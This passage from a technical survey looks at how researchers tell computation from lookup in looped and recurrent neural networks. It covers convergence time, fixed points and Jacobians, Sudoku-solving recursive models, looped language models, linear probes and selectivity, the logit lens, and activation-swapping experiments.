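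An older measure, the asymptotic-alignment score, compares only final states. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) run a network on two problems until it settles, then run each problem again from the other's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between each problem's two final states. A score of 1 means that the starting state did not affect the direction of the final state.

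They proposed that networks with high scores make better use of extra steps on harder problems. On 64-bit running parity, a network with a score of 0.99 had 100% accuracy, while one with a score of 0.62 had 67%. They also changed the score deliberately. Starting some training runs from random states raised both the score and accuracy, and penalising agreement between end points lowered them.

A high score still doesn't show that a network computed anything. The gradual lookup would score 1, because it approaches (3, 4) from any starting point. Zhang and colleagues criticise measurements taken late in a run more broadly, because once a state has stopped moving, successive states are nearly identical whatever happened earlier. For example, the immediate lookup and the procedure are both at (3, 4) after three steps. In the 64 networks they had trained to perfect accuracy, relative updates were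 below 0.01 for the final third of the loops on solved problems. The similarity between successive loops was at best weakly related to how well these networks did on longer problems.

They then tested which measurements on problems of training length predicted accuracy on longer ones, using three groups of 16 networks that differed only in their random seed. On the four-object task, the speed of left-to-right progress had a rank correlation of 0.87 with later accuracy, against 0.31 for the alignment score. On parity, the share of the sequence that the network finished within its loops had a correlation of 0.58, against 0.21. On the five-object task, the figures were 0.90 and −0.66, so networks with higher alignment scores tended to do worse, probably because some failed networks quickly settle on the same wrong state wherever they start.

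The comparison was somewhat uneven because the share of the sequence finished is itself close to a measure of accuracy, and many of the five-object networks never learned the task, so their failure on longer problems was easy to predict. Both sets of results can also be right. Anil and colleagues compared networks with different depths, learning rates and training methods, and a score that separates good setups from bad ones may be of little use for ranking networks that share a setup.

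### Quick computation and slow retrieval

A short convergence time doesn't rule out computation, as the parallel scan for parity showed. *Gated QKAN-FWP* (2026) explains, for one type of sequence model, how the same method works for any associative operation, meaning one where $(ab)c = a(bc)$. Each round does many operations at once, and the total number of operations stays roughly proportional to the number of items. Combining rearrangements is associative, so the left-to-right progress in the group word problems came from training and wasn't required by the task.

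A rising convergence time does not rule out retrieval either. In Saul Sternberg's classic memory experiment, people hold a short list of items in mind and decide whether a new item was on it. *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* reports that response time increases by an average of 37 milliseconds for each additional item on the list. The usual explanation is that people scan the list, which is a procedure of sorts, but its length depends on how much they have stored. A test on a network should therefore lengthen the problem without increasing the number of facts the network has to search.

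The way researchers measure distance can also make the number of steps grow with problem length. The gradual lookup takes six steps to come within 0.1 of its answer if it starts 5 units away, seven if it starts 10 units away, and eight if it starts 20 units away. If longer problems start proportionally further away, each doubling in length adds one step, as in a parallel scan. This could easily happen in a transformer, because it has a vector for every position and its combined state therefore gets longer with the input. Dividing each distance by the starting distance removes the effect in this example. Researchers can also check for it by decoding the answer at each position.

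A network can also alternate between retrieval and computation on the same problem. *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* describes networks that add by keeping a running total.

The researchers trained the networks on problems that needed up to five counts and tested them on up to nine. The networks handled the longer counts, and their response time rose linearly with the number of counts. Their hidden states contained two number lines, one for quickly retrieving the starting value and another for the slow count that followed. Presumably, retrieval adds a fixed amount of time to every response and counting produces the linear rise.

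The linear response time is unsurprising, because training required the networks to report the running count at every step and fed it back to them. Their success on counts of six to nine is stronger evidence that they had learned a reusable update. They did best when their activity stayed within regions that it had visited during training and where the networks behaved almost linearly.

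## Interpreting states that settle, cycle or keep moving

Convergence time shows when a state stopped moving, but not whether it would stay there after a disturbance or what it was doing in runs where it never stopped. To answer these questions, researchers use dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of rules applied repeatedly to their own results.

### Fixed points, cycles and small nudges

Suppose a network updates its state by $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$ while its input stays the same. A *fixed point* is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged, so $F(h^*) = h^*$. A *cycle* is a series of states that the network visits in order before returning to the first. An *attractor* is a fixed point, cycle or other set of states to which all nearby states converge.

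In the two-state parity machine, reading a 0 leaves the running bit unchanged, so both states are fixed points as long as the zeros continue. On a string of ones, the bit goes 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a cycle of length two. The machine computes parity by cycling this way, so a network that never settles may be working correctly.

*Local stability* depends on what happens to a small nudge to the state. Adding a nudge $\delta$ to $h_t$ changes the next state by about $J_t\,\delta$. The Jacobian matrix $J_t$ holds the rate at which each number in the next state changes with each number in the current one. The gradual lookup in the previous section halves its distance to (3, 4) at every step, so it also halves every nudge, which makes (3, 4) a stable fixed point.

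Other cases depend on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series models, uses them to classify fixed points. If every eigenvalue has a size below 1, all small nudges eventually die out. A negative eigenvalue makes a nudge switch sides at each step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it spiral.

A nudge can grow before it dies out. Take

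$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a nudge of length 1 in the second direction grows to a length of about 10 after one step. Its length falls to about 5 after four steps and 0.2 after ten, so growth over a single step does not prove instability.

The task does not determine which pattern a network shows. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained networks with the same architecture and objective to the same accuracy. The networks still showed different kinds of dynamics, depending strongly on their initial weights.

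### Why settling fits recall as well as computation

Hopfield networks, which retrieve memories by settling, can also solve problems that way. If each unit $s_i$ is either 1 or −1 and a weight $w_{ij}$ connects each pair, updating one unit at a time never raises the energy

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

The network comes to rest when no single change would lower the energy.

Storing the pattern (1, 1, −1) in a three-unit network with the classic learning rule produces the weights $w_{12} = 1$, $w_{13} = -1$ and $w_{23} = -1$. An engineer would choose the same weights for a puzzle in which units 1 and 2 must match and unit 3 must differ from both. From (1, −1, −1), unit 2 flips and the network rests at (1, 1, −1). The network has both recalled a stored pattern and solved the puzzle, and its trajectory fits both descriptions equally well.

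*On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks* (2023) covers Hopfield networks whose connections represent the constraints of a logic problem. Such a network settles on a locally optimal solution, which may still break some constraints. If the network also learns from the states it settles into, it forms an associative memory of its own behaviour, which can help it find better solutions. In *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits*, Hopfield used energy functions to describe a memory circuit and a related circuit that solves Sudoku puzzles.

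Larger problems reveal the difference between a memory and a solver, because a memory settles on stored patterns or blends of them, while a solver can settle on a correct answer that was never stored. The problems must therefore be new to the network. Sudoku is suitable because every puzzle has the same rules: each row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit once. In the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark, no test puzzle is a training puzzle with its digits renamed or its rows reordered.

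### Tiny Recursive Models on hard Sudokus

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied Tiny Recursive Models, small networks that repeatedly update a high-level state and a low-level state. One model used attention to pass information between cells, and the other used an MLP, a simpler kind of layer. Both normally stop after 16 steps, but the researchers ran them to step 512 on 1,000 hard puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme.

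By step 512 the attention model had solved 87.5% of the puzzles, up from 59.2% at step 16, and the MLP model had solved 91.9%, up from 74.4%. More than two-thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were therefore unfinished runs. Of the 875 puzzles the attention model solved, it kept the correct answer to 859 once it had found it, and it lost the other 16 answers but recovered them by step 512.

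The attention model's late-succeeding runs reached a solution at a median of step 62. At step 16, their low-level states were still changing by a median of 76% per step, compared with 2.5% in runs that had already succeeded. The states in runs that never succeeded were changing about as much as those in the late runs. The amount of change at step 16 therefore distinguished runs that had already succeeded from the rest, but it didn't predict which of the rest would succeed later.

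Comparing all runs at the same step also mixes states from before and after the solution. Krishna and colleagues instead counted steps relative to the one where each run first produced the correct grid. In the late runs, movement stayed roughly level until that step. The median relative update of the high-level state then jumped from 0.238 to 0.878, and in 99.3% of these runs the update at the solving step was the largest so far. Movement then fell by more than a factor of ten. Many earlier steps had changed the digits in the grid with much smaller updates, so new digits alone don't explain the jump.

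The researchers also used the Jacobian to measure gain, the factor by which a tiny nudge grows or shrinks in one step. The table gives median gains for the attention model.

| Puzzles | Gain along the direction of travel, step 16 | Gain along the direction of travel, step 512 | Largest gain in any direction, step 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 (592) | 0.83 | 0.25 | 26.8 |
| Solved later (283) | 2.28 | 0.31 | 26.9 |
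| Never solved (125) | 3.44 | 2.09 | 316.9 |

After the network reaches a solution, small nudges to its hidden state shrink along the direction in which the state is already moving, but some nudges in other directions still grow. This contrast is new information, but the low gain along the direction of travel is not really a separate finding. That gain roughly equals the length of one update divided by the length of the previous update, so it has to be below 1 when updates are shrinking.

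A nudge to the hidden state can grow sharply in one step without undoing the solution. In solved states of the attention model, a nudge in the worst direction typically grew about 28-fold in one step but shrank to 11% of its original size within 16 steps, much like the nudge in the matrix example. In the MLP model, it was still 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps, with an uncertainty range of 0.87 to 2.74, so it isn't clear whether such nudges eventually die out.

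A table of training answers cannot explain the network's success on these puzzles, but its solution times don't look like those of an orderly search either. The benchmark rates each puzzle by how often a conventional solver backtracks. If the network worked similarly, higher-rated puzzles should take it longer. Instead, the attention model solved them slightly sooner (rank correlation −0.10), and the puzzles it never solved had a lower median rating than those it solved early (20 against 27). The network may use a method for which different puzzles are hard, or its solution times may depend partly on luck.

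### Guessing or refining

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a larger design that Tiny Recursive Models simplify, solves a puzzle is close to luck. Its error fell smoothly with each step when averaged over many puzzles, but on single puzzles it dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many steps, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never got there. Sudden drops at different times produce a smooth average, which is why Krishna and colleagues' alignment is useful.

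Some HRM runs settled on a wrong answer. In one example, Ren and Liu started the model from many points on a plane through its state space and found two attractors, one correct and one false, with a clear boundary between them. The state moved towards whichever was closer. At the false attractor, the grid broke fewer Sudoku rules than the grids around it, so the model would have had to break slightly more rules before it could reach the correct answer.

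Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, in the sense that it settles at the first fixed point it reaches. As further evidence, they report that HRM sometimes failed on puzzles with a single empty cell, and that on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Adding easier puzzles to the training set eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on the hard test puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original model therefore had not learned a general rule for filling in a missing digit, though the architecture could learn to handle these cases.

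Renaming the digits in a Sudoku doesn't change its logic, but taking a majority vote over HRM's answers to nine renamed copies raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and votes from ten saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%. A procedure that treated all digits alike would solve either all the copies or none, so HRM's success depends partly on arbitrary details such as how the digits are named.

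Many standard search algorithms start from an arbitrary guess, reduce the number of broken rules, get stuck and try again from elsewhere. Ren and Liu's results are compatible with HRM doing an imperfect search of this type, so they don't imply that it is a lookup table. However, Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that HRM works by minimising broken rules.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, altered HRM's states and described its computation more favourably, as "constraint-aware iterative refinement". Freezing the high-level state near the start of a Sudoku run reduced per-cell accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing it around the eighth of 16 steps had little effect. Substituting the high-level state from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle. On mazes, most of the route formed in the first update, and the low-level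 state carried it through the intermediate steps.

These experiments add evidence that HRM carries a puzzle-specific solution from one step to the next instead of starting over each time. They don't show that the solution improves gradually. The accuracy figures are averages over puzzles, so even if every run improved in a single jump, freezing late would do less harm because more runs would already have made theirs. Rodrigues and Kang also found that copying a later state into an earlier step of the same run slightly improved accuracy, but this would give the run a head start whether improvement is gradual or sudden.

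The two readings therefore conflict less than their names suggest. Ren and Liu's account also requires a state that persists between steps, because the state stays near one attractor before moving to another. The two readings still differ on whether a run makes hidden progress while its error stays level.

Krishna and colleagues nudged the hidden states of Tiny Recursive Models. In unfinished runs, nudges of one ten-thousandth of the state's length, even in random directions, grew until they were comparable in size to the state itself. A tiny change can send an unfinished run along a very different path, which makes steady progress along a planned route less likely. A stronger test would check whether the nudged runs also reach the solution at very different times.

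False fixed points do not explain every failure, since the typical unsolved run of a Tiny Recursive Model was still moving at step 512. Other designs do settle on wrong answers. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) tested the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which stops when its state has nearly stopped changing. All its runs on Sudoku-Extreme stopped within the allowed time, 8.9% of them on a wrong answer. FPRM has a controller that gradually shortens its steps, which may have stopped some of those runs before they reached a true fixed point.

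### Settling in looped language models

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems. The states soon settled in three of them: Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to use loops.

Whether such a model appears to settle or cycle depends on what counts as a step. For example, if a loop has one layer that adds 3 and another that halves the result, a starting value of 3 becomes 6, 3, 6, 3 and so on. A researcher who records the state once per loop sees a fixed point at 3, while one who records it after every layer sees a cycle. Blayney and colleagues prove more generally that if a whole loop returns a state unchanged, the state after each layer also repeats from loop to loop. The attention patterns then repeat too, so further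 loops do almost the same thing to almost the same values, and this sort of cycle is not a sign that the model still has work to do.

The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting even though its updates became small. Small updates can add up: if the step at loop $t$ has length $1/t$ and always points the same way, the hundredth step is only 0.01 long, but the state still moves 2.3 units between loops 100 and 1,000. A low relative update is therefore weak evidence of a fixed point unless the researcher also checks how far the state travels over many loops. Ouro was trained with only four loops, and its performance falls when it runs for more.

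*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, which introduced Huginn, described tokens whose states circle or move steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found that such tokens are rare. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point, or 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's character came before the question. They chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact figures are uncertain, but these tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

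The strongest evidence against using settling to infer what a model has learned is that models with random weights can settle too. Blayney and colleagues looped untrained 12-layer models. Most designs settled if they received the input again at every loop, and none settled without it. An untrained model has learned neither answers nor a procedure, so its settling can only come from the architecture.

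Settling matters when a model runs for more loops than its training allowed. In small versions of Parcae, the researchers directly set the factor that multiplies the old state in each loop before the layers add their own changes. With a factor of 0.25, predictions stayed consistent far beyond the 16 loops allowed in training, but with a factor of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

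The training method also affects whether a model settles. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to use exactly five loops. With ordinary training, running 64 loops raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25%. When the training signal reached only the last two loops, the increase was at most 2%, although predictions at five loops were somewhat worse. Huang and colleagues explain that the shorter signal does not reward the model for doing a particular job in an early loop, so the model learns to improve whatever state it receives. A model that settles well may therefore have had less training pressure to divide its work into distinct steps.

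Tokens in the same text can settle at very different times. In a 100-million-parameter model of Huginn's design, Huang and colleagues recorded the loop after which each token's relative update stayed below 2%. Some later tokens settled before earlier ones, and the rank correlation between position and settling time was only 0.14. Zhang and colleagues' transformers, which solved rearrangement problems from left to right, would presumably have shown a much stronger correlation.

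Ordinary text doesn't require each token to wait for all the previous ones, so the weak correlation does not rule out step-by-step work on a few tokens. A token may settle early because the model recalled a common phrase or because it finished a short computation. Telling these apart requires decoding the states, as researchers have tried to do with Huginn.

### Oscillation that outlasts the work

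A state can also keep moving after the useful computation has finished. If a leftover oscillation shrinks by a factor $r$ at every step, it falls to 1% of its original size after $\ln 100 / (-\ln r)$ steps, which is 44 steps for $r = 0.9$ and about 460 for $r = 0.99$. If the slow oscillation also affects the rest of the state, the whole state appears to settle at the slower rate.

Park and Rusch found oscillations of this kind in FPRM, where the state flips from side to side, and in HRM, where it spirals. When a run was close to a correct solution, they used the Jacobian to identify the slowest oscillating component, removed it once, and let the network continue its normal updates. The network settled sooner, by about the amount the Jacobian predicted. In FPRM, settling time fell from 218 layer applications to 162, and they confirmed that the answer stayed the same. Convergence time had therefore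 been longer than the time the network needed to reach its answer.

The timing of the intervention mattered. Accuracy fell when Park and Rusch kept suppressing FPRM's side-to-side motion before the answer had stabilised, so some of that early motion had been useful. They tested only puzzle solvers, so their results don't show whether the rare orbits in Huginn are useful or left over.

In a model called QRR, each token's state can rotate without affecting the answer, and the stopping rule ignores this rotation. On Sudoku-Extreme, QRR stopped at a median of step 27, compared with 122 for FPRM, and 99.9% of the QRR runs that stopped had the right answer. The raw state can keep rotating after the model stops, so a researcher who measured only its movement could mistake a finished run for an unfinished one.

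## Checking whether intermediate results appear in order

How a hidden state moves reveals little about what it contains. If a network works through a problem step by step, its intermediate results should become readable in the order the procedure produces them. Researchers can test this with linear probes.

### Predictions from two strategies

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) developed the test on arithmetic with brackets in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained small recurrent networks to read an expression such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and give its value. They described two strategies such a network could follow.

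In the recursive strategy, the network evaluates the expression inside each pair of brackets separately and stores the unfinished outer sums until it needs them. In the cumulative strategy, it updates a running total by adding or subtracting each number as soon as it arrives. To do this, it must track whether a minus sign outside the brackets has reversed the signs inside them. Both strategies give −1 for this expression, but their intermediate values differ.

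| Strategy | After 5 | After 2 | After 3 | After 7 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Cumulative | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each strategy's values from the hidden state after every symbol. They used their best gated recurrent unit, a network that learns how much of its old state to keep. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, two more than any in training, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted whether the network was in adding or subtracting mode, with 93% accuracy on expressions of this length.

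The fit was imperfect. A running total should stay the same while the network reads a bracket, but the value the probe decoded changed at every symbol. The probes also did very well on expressions nested to the left, such as ((5 − 2) + 3), and badly on those nested to the right, such as (5 − (2 + 3)). The two strategies produce the same values on purely left-nested expressions, so the good fit there doesn't favour either one. The evidence for the cumulative strategy comes from mixed expressions, and Hupkes and colleagues concluded only that the network roughly approximates it.

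The order in which intermediate results appear is weak evidence of step-by-step computation in a network like this one. The network reads the numbers one by one, so a total that includes the third number cannot appear before the third number does. The order is more informative in a looped transformer, which has the whole problem from the first loop.

### The procedure and its control

Sesodia and colleagues used probes in this way on their ring task. They calculated every node on each walk, recorded the hidden state before the first layer and after every layer, and trained a separate probe for each hop at each of these points. For an eight-hop walk and a 32-layer model, this requires 8 × 33 = 264 probes. In the main version, they fitted the probes on 4,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 different ones.

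They also trained a control probe for each combination, using shuffled labels, and subtracted its score. The difference is called *selectivity*:

$$S_{\ell,h} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}}(\ell,h) - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}(\ell,h),$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the hop. A node counts as readable where its selectivity is at least 0.5, and the first such layer is its *onset*. If the onsets come one after another as the network runs, a plot of hop against layer looks like a staircase.

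Hewitt and Liang introduced selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to help determine how much of a probe's score reflects the probe's own ability to memorise. They gave each word a random part-of-speech label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did nearly the same on the real task, but the control showed that the second could memorise much more. When selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether a probe has exploited spurious features, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

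Plain shuffling is an easier control to pass. A probe that memorises shuffled labels on some rings gains nothing when tested on others. Sesodia and colleagues found that their control probes never scored above 0.19, compared with 0.06 for guessing. Subtracting the control score therefore removes little more than the score from guessing. The comparison with an untrained model, described earlier, is a more useful control here.

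### Looped and separate layers on the ring task

The main comparison was between a block of four layers looped eight times and a stack of 32 separate layers. Both apply 32 layers to each problem, but the stack has 25.7 million parameters and the looped model has 3.2 million. The training signal came only from the final layer and did not include the nodes between the start and the answer. The table shows how many of five training runs reached 80% accuracy at every hop count from 1 to 15.

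| Learning rate | Looped block | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The separate layers can represent a solution, but they learn one over a narrower range of learning rates than the looped model does. On rings of 32 nodes, one of the looped model's three runs solved walks of up to six hops. Its other two runs and all three runs of the separate layers got no further than one hop.

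Both models learned the task at the middle learning rate, so the researchers could compare two working solutions. These are the onsets by layer on four-hop walks.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run A | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run B | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run C | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Separate layers, run A | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Separate layers, run B | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
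| Separate layers, run C | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped model, the nodes on the route appear step by step, one after another. In the model with separate layers, almost all of them appear from layer 25 onwards, though one node in run B appears much earlier. The nodes still appear almost in order, so the two models differ mainly in when the nodes appear and how far apart they are.

The probes don't show what the separate layers do before layer 25, because they read only one position, just before the answer. A model could join links at other positions and move the results to that position late. The late onsets therefore don't show that the first 25 layers were idle, or that the model looked the answer up.

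A staircase can also appear without looping. When Sesodia and colleagues added a training signal at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the stack, the stack solved the task in two of five runs at the highest learning rate. In the more accurate of these runs, the three nodes and the answer became readable at layers 10, 17, 22 and 24. The added signal used the same target outputs as the final layer and did not specify the intermediate nodes.

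Probes can also compare two routes to the same answer, much as Hupkes and colleagues compared two strategies. The researchers could tell that a looped model went forwards on 12-hop walks because selectivity peaked at 0.92 to 0.96 for each node on the forward route, but at only 0.29 for the three nodes on the backward route.

### Hops per loop

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether each loop makes one hop by probing three looped models on eight-hop walks. All three models apply 32 layers in total, but they divide them into loops differently.

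| Block and loops | Pace on an eight-hop walk |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 loops | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finishing by loop 12 |
| 4 layers, 8 loops | About two loops for the first hop, then one or two hops per loop |
| 8 layers, 4 loops | Several hops per loop, finishing in loop 4 |

The first model had more loops than it needed, and no further nodes became readable in the extra ones. A researcher who expected one result per loop would have misread both this model and the one with four loops.

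Block size explains part of this, because a loop of eight layers can do more than a loop of two. The models' speeds are closer when counted in layers, with the first model finishing by layer 24 and the last somewhere between layers 25 and 32. But block size cannot explain all of it, because in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, speed varied with the number of loops allowed in training even when the block stayed the same.

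### What the model's own output layer shows

A probe may pick up information that the model does not use, so Sesodia and colleagues also used the logit lens. They stopped the four-layer model after each loop of an eight-hop walk and checked which node it would have output.

In one run, the output followed the walk. After loop 4 the model assigned the fourth node a probability of 0.53, and after loop 7 it assigned the seventh a probability of 1.00. Nodes the walk had already passed never received more than 0.10, although probes could still read each of them for about two more loops. The state seems to keep a fading record of earlier nodes, which the output layer does not use.

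This pattern appeared in only one run for each number of loops. In the other runs, the output layer gave only the final answer, even where probes could decode the intermediate nodes. The logit lens alone would have missed most of the staircases. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why an earlier study, which used the lens but no probes, found little step-by-step structure in Huginn.

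### Copying a walk from another run

Neither readout shows that the model uses the nodes. Sesodia and colleagues therefore copied in states from a donor run with the same ring but a different starting node, then ran the remaining loops. They used six-hop walks and the model with eight loops. They copied the states at two positions because some nodes have two-digit names, and copying only the first position usually left the second digit unchanged.

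Copying the states after the second loop changed all the answers to the donor's in two of the five runs, and 97% of them in a third. A fourth run gave only the donor's answers once the copying took place after loop 6. The fifth, which solved only 76% of these questions without copying, gave the donor's answer 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the loop after which the states were copied.

The early swaps are the most informative. After two loops on four-hop walks, probes could decode only the first node, so the donor's answer was probably not yet in the copied state and the later loops had to compute it. After six loops, the donor's walk may already have been complete.

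Swaps between different rings are a stricter test. Suppose the donor has reached node 6 after two of its six hops. If the copied state marks only the current node, the recipient should take four more hops from node 6 along its own ring and usually end at a node that answers neither original question. One run did this in at most 19% of cases. The other four runs, and all runs of the model with 16 loops, did it no more often than chance, about 6%.

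Later loops thus depend on the copied state, but that state does not simply mark the current node in a way that works on any ring. It might also carry information about the donor's links, or it might identify the node by its place in the shuffled list of links, which differs from prompt to prompt. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why a missing staircase does not prove lookup

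One run of the model with 16 loops answered 99% of the eight-hop questions, but hops 2 to 7 never became readable. This run differed from the runs that produced a clear staircase only in its random seed.

The same run's results on four-hop walks suggest that the threshold is partly responsible. Selectivity for hops 2 and 3 peaked at 0.33 and 0.30, compared with 0.96 for both in another run. These scores are too low for the nodes to count as readable, but they are well above zero, so the state held some information about both. After loop 13, the output layer gave hop 2, hop 3 and the answer a probability of 0.28 each, and it gave the answer a high probability only after the last loop. The model may have stored the nodes in a form that a linear probe cannot separate, or it may have used a different method.

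A model that uses a different method can skip some of the expected intermediate results. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which each hop goes back to an earlier occurrence of a token and reads the token after it. They proved that a transformer can cover $k$ hops in about $\log k$ layers by joining short jumps into longer ones, as in the parallel method for the ring. Their trained models learned a similar solution. Probes for the nodes that such a model skips could fail even though the model is computing the answer rather than recalling it.

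Researchers can work out what should be readable from the hidden states under each candidate method, as Hupkes and colleagues did. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* applies this approach to language models that track a series of rearrangements and give the arrangement after each one. If the model works from left to right, each layer should make one more arrangement readable. If it combines neighbouring blocks, the number of readable arrangements should double with each layer. After six layers on a series of 100, about 6 arrangements should be readable if the model works from left to right, and 64 if it combines blocks. A method that needs only a fixed number of layers would make all the arrangements readable at the same depth.

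The trained models matched the doubling pattern, and none matched the left-to-right one. A researcher looking only for a step at every layer would have missed the computation. A model that uses either method must show that method's predicted pattern, but showing the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses the method.

### Why a staircase does not prove use

Networks often hold information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

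Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained by other researchers. In a related comparison, replacing them with random starting vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. The ring models started from random weights, so they inherited nothing this way. But a probe may also be able to read a value because it is a simple function of something else in the state. For example, the nesting depth of brackets is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read depth from any state that holds both counts.

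That example comes from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), which examines a common test of whether a model uses a readable value. Researchers delete the direction in the hidden state that the probe relies on and see whether accuracy falls. Jiang trained a new probe after each deletion, and it usually recovered almost all of the original accuracy, so the deletion had not removed the information.

Suppose a network stores the running parity bit in two coordinates and the probe uses the first. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the bit from the second. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second. The bit is still in the state in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network depends on it.

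Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Values that had seemed irrelevant after a single deletion therefore mattered a great deal. Deleting a probe's direction did the most damage several layers before the layer where the value was easiest to read, so the steps of a staircase may not mark the layers where the model uses each result.

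### A staircase made of stored facts

In the ring task, the prompt contains all the links. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, instead studied looped models that had memorised invented biographies in training, including each person's birth city and employer. They began with questions that need only one fact. In models with eight loops, the facts were almost fully readable after an average of 3.9 loops for models that had memorised 20,000 people, and after 6.7 loops for those that had memorised 100,000.

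Although this is pure lookup, the answer emerges gradually, and more slowly when the model has stored more facts. When the researchers trained similar models to give the answer after every loop, the facts were readable after the first loop. A staircase requires different results to appear one after another, so a single value that becomes clearer from loop to loop does not count as one.

Massoli and colleagues then studied chains of facts, using a model from earlier work that had learned 2,000 facts about 200 entities. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, as in "the employer of the mother of Anna". Following each relation is a lookup, but the whole chain is iterative because each lookup needs the previous result. The entities along the chain became readable in order, although the model's own output layer rarely gave any of them as its answer.

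A model cannot always use an entity that researchers can read from its hidden states. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped transformer that should find the middle entity of a two-hop question in its first loop and use it in the second, but its accuracy on test questions was far from perfect. According to the summary by Massoli and colleagues, the middle entity can be readable but in a form that does not suit the next loop.

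To test directly whether the model uses these intermediate results, they ran it on ten-hop questions and found the furthest entity that probes could reliably read at each loop. At that entity's position, they replaced only the 199-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional state that the probe uses to tell entities apart. They took the replacement from a donor run that had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. For swaps at the start of loops 2 to 5, the final answer matched the donor run's in 79% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% to 21% for changes of the same size in random directions.

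The two runs had the same relations left, so the correct continuation was also the donor's own answer. The same-ring swaps share this weakness. But the change spread gradually along the chain. One loop after swaps at loops 2 to 4, probes read each of the donor's next two entities in at least 81% of cases and the third in 31% to 71%, while the fourth was almost unaffected. This would be surprising if the copied part had simply contained the final answer. The evidence comes from one trained model, so other models may behave differently.

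Massoli and colleagues also took replacements from runs that had reached the same entity through different relations. The model then kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so the route to an entity made almost no difference to the rest of the chain.

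## Checking whether different inputs lead to the same state

Once a network has an intermediate result, how it reached that result should no longer matter, as Massoli and colleagues found for chains of facts. Researchers can test this more generally by checking whether inputs that call for the same future answers lead to the same hidden state.

The strings 11 and 0110 both have parity 0, and whatever bits come next, the correct answers are the same for both. A network that keeps only a running bit is therefore in the same state after either string, while a network that stores each string separately has a different state for each. For strings of up to ten bits, including the empty string at the start, the full tree of stored strings has

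$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 1{,}024 = 2{,}047$$

states, while the running bit has two. Both solutions give the right answer for every string in the tree. They differ at the eleventh bit, where the tree has no stored branch to follow and the running bit flips or stays the same as usual.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

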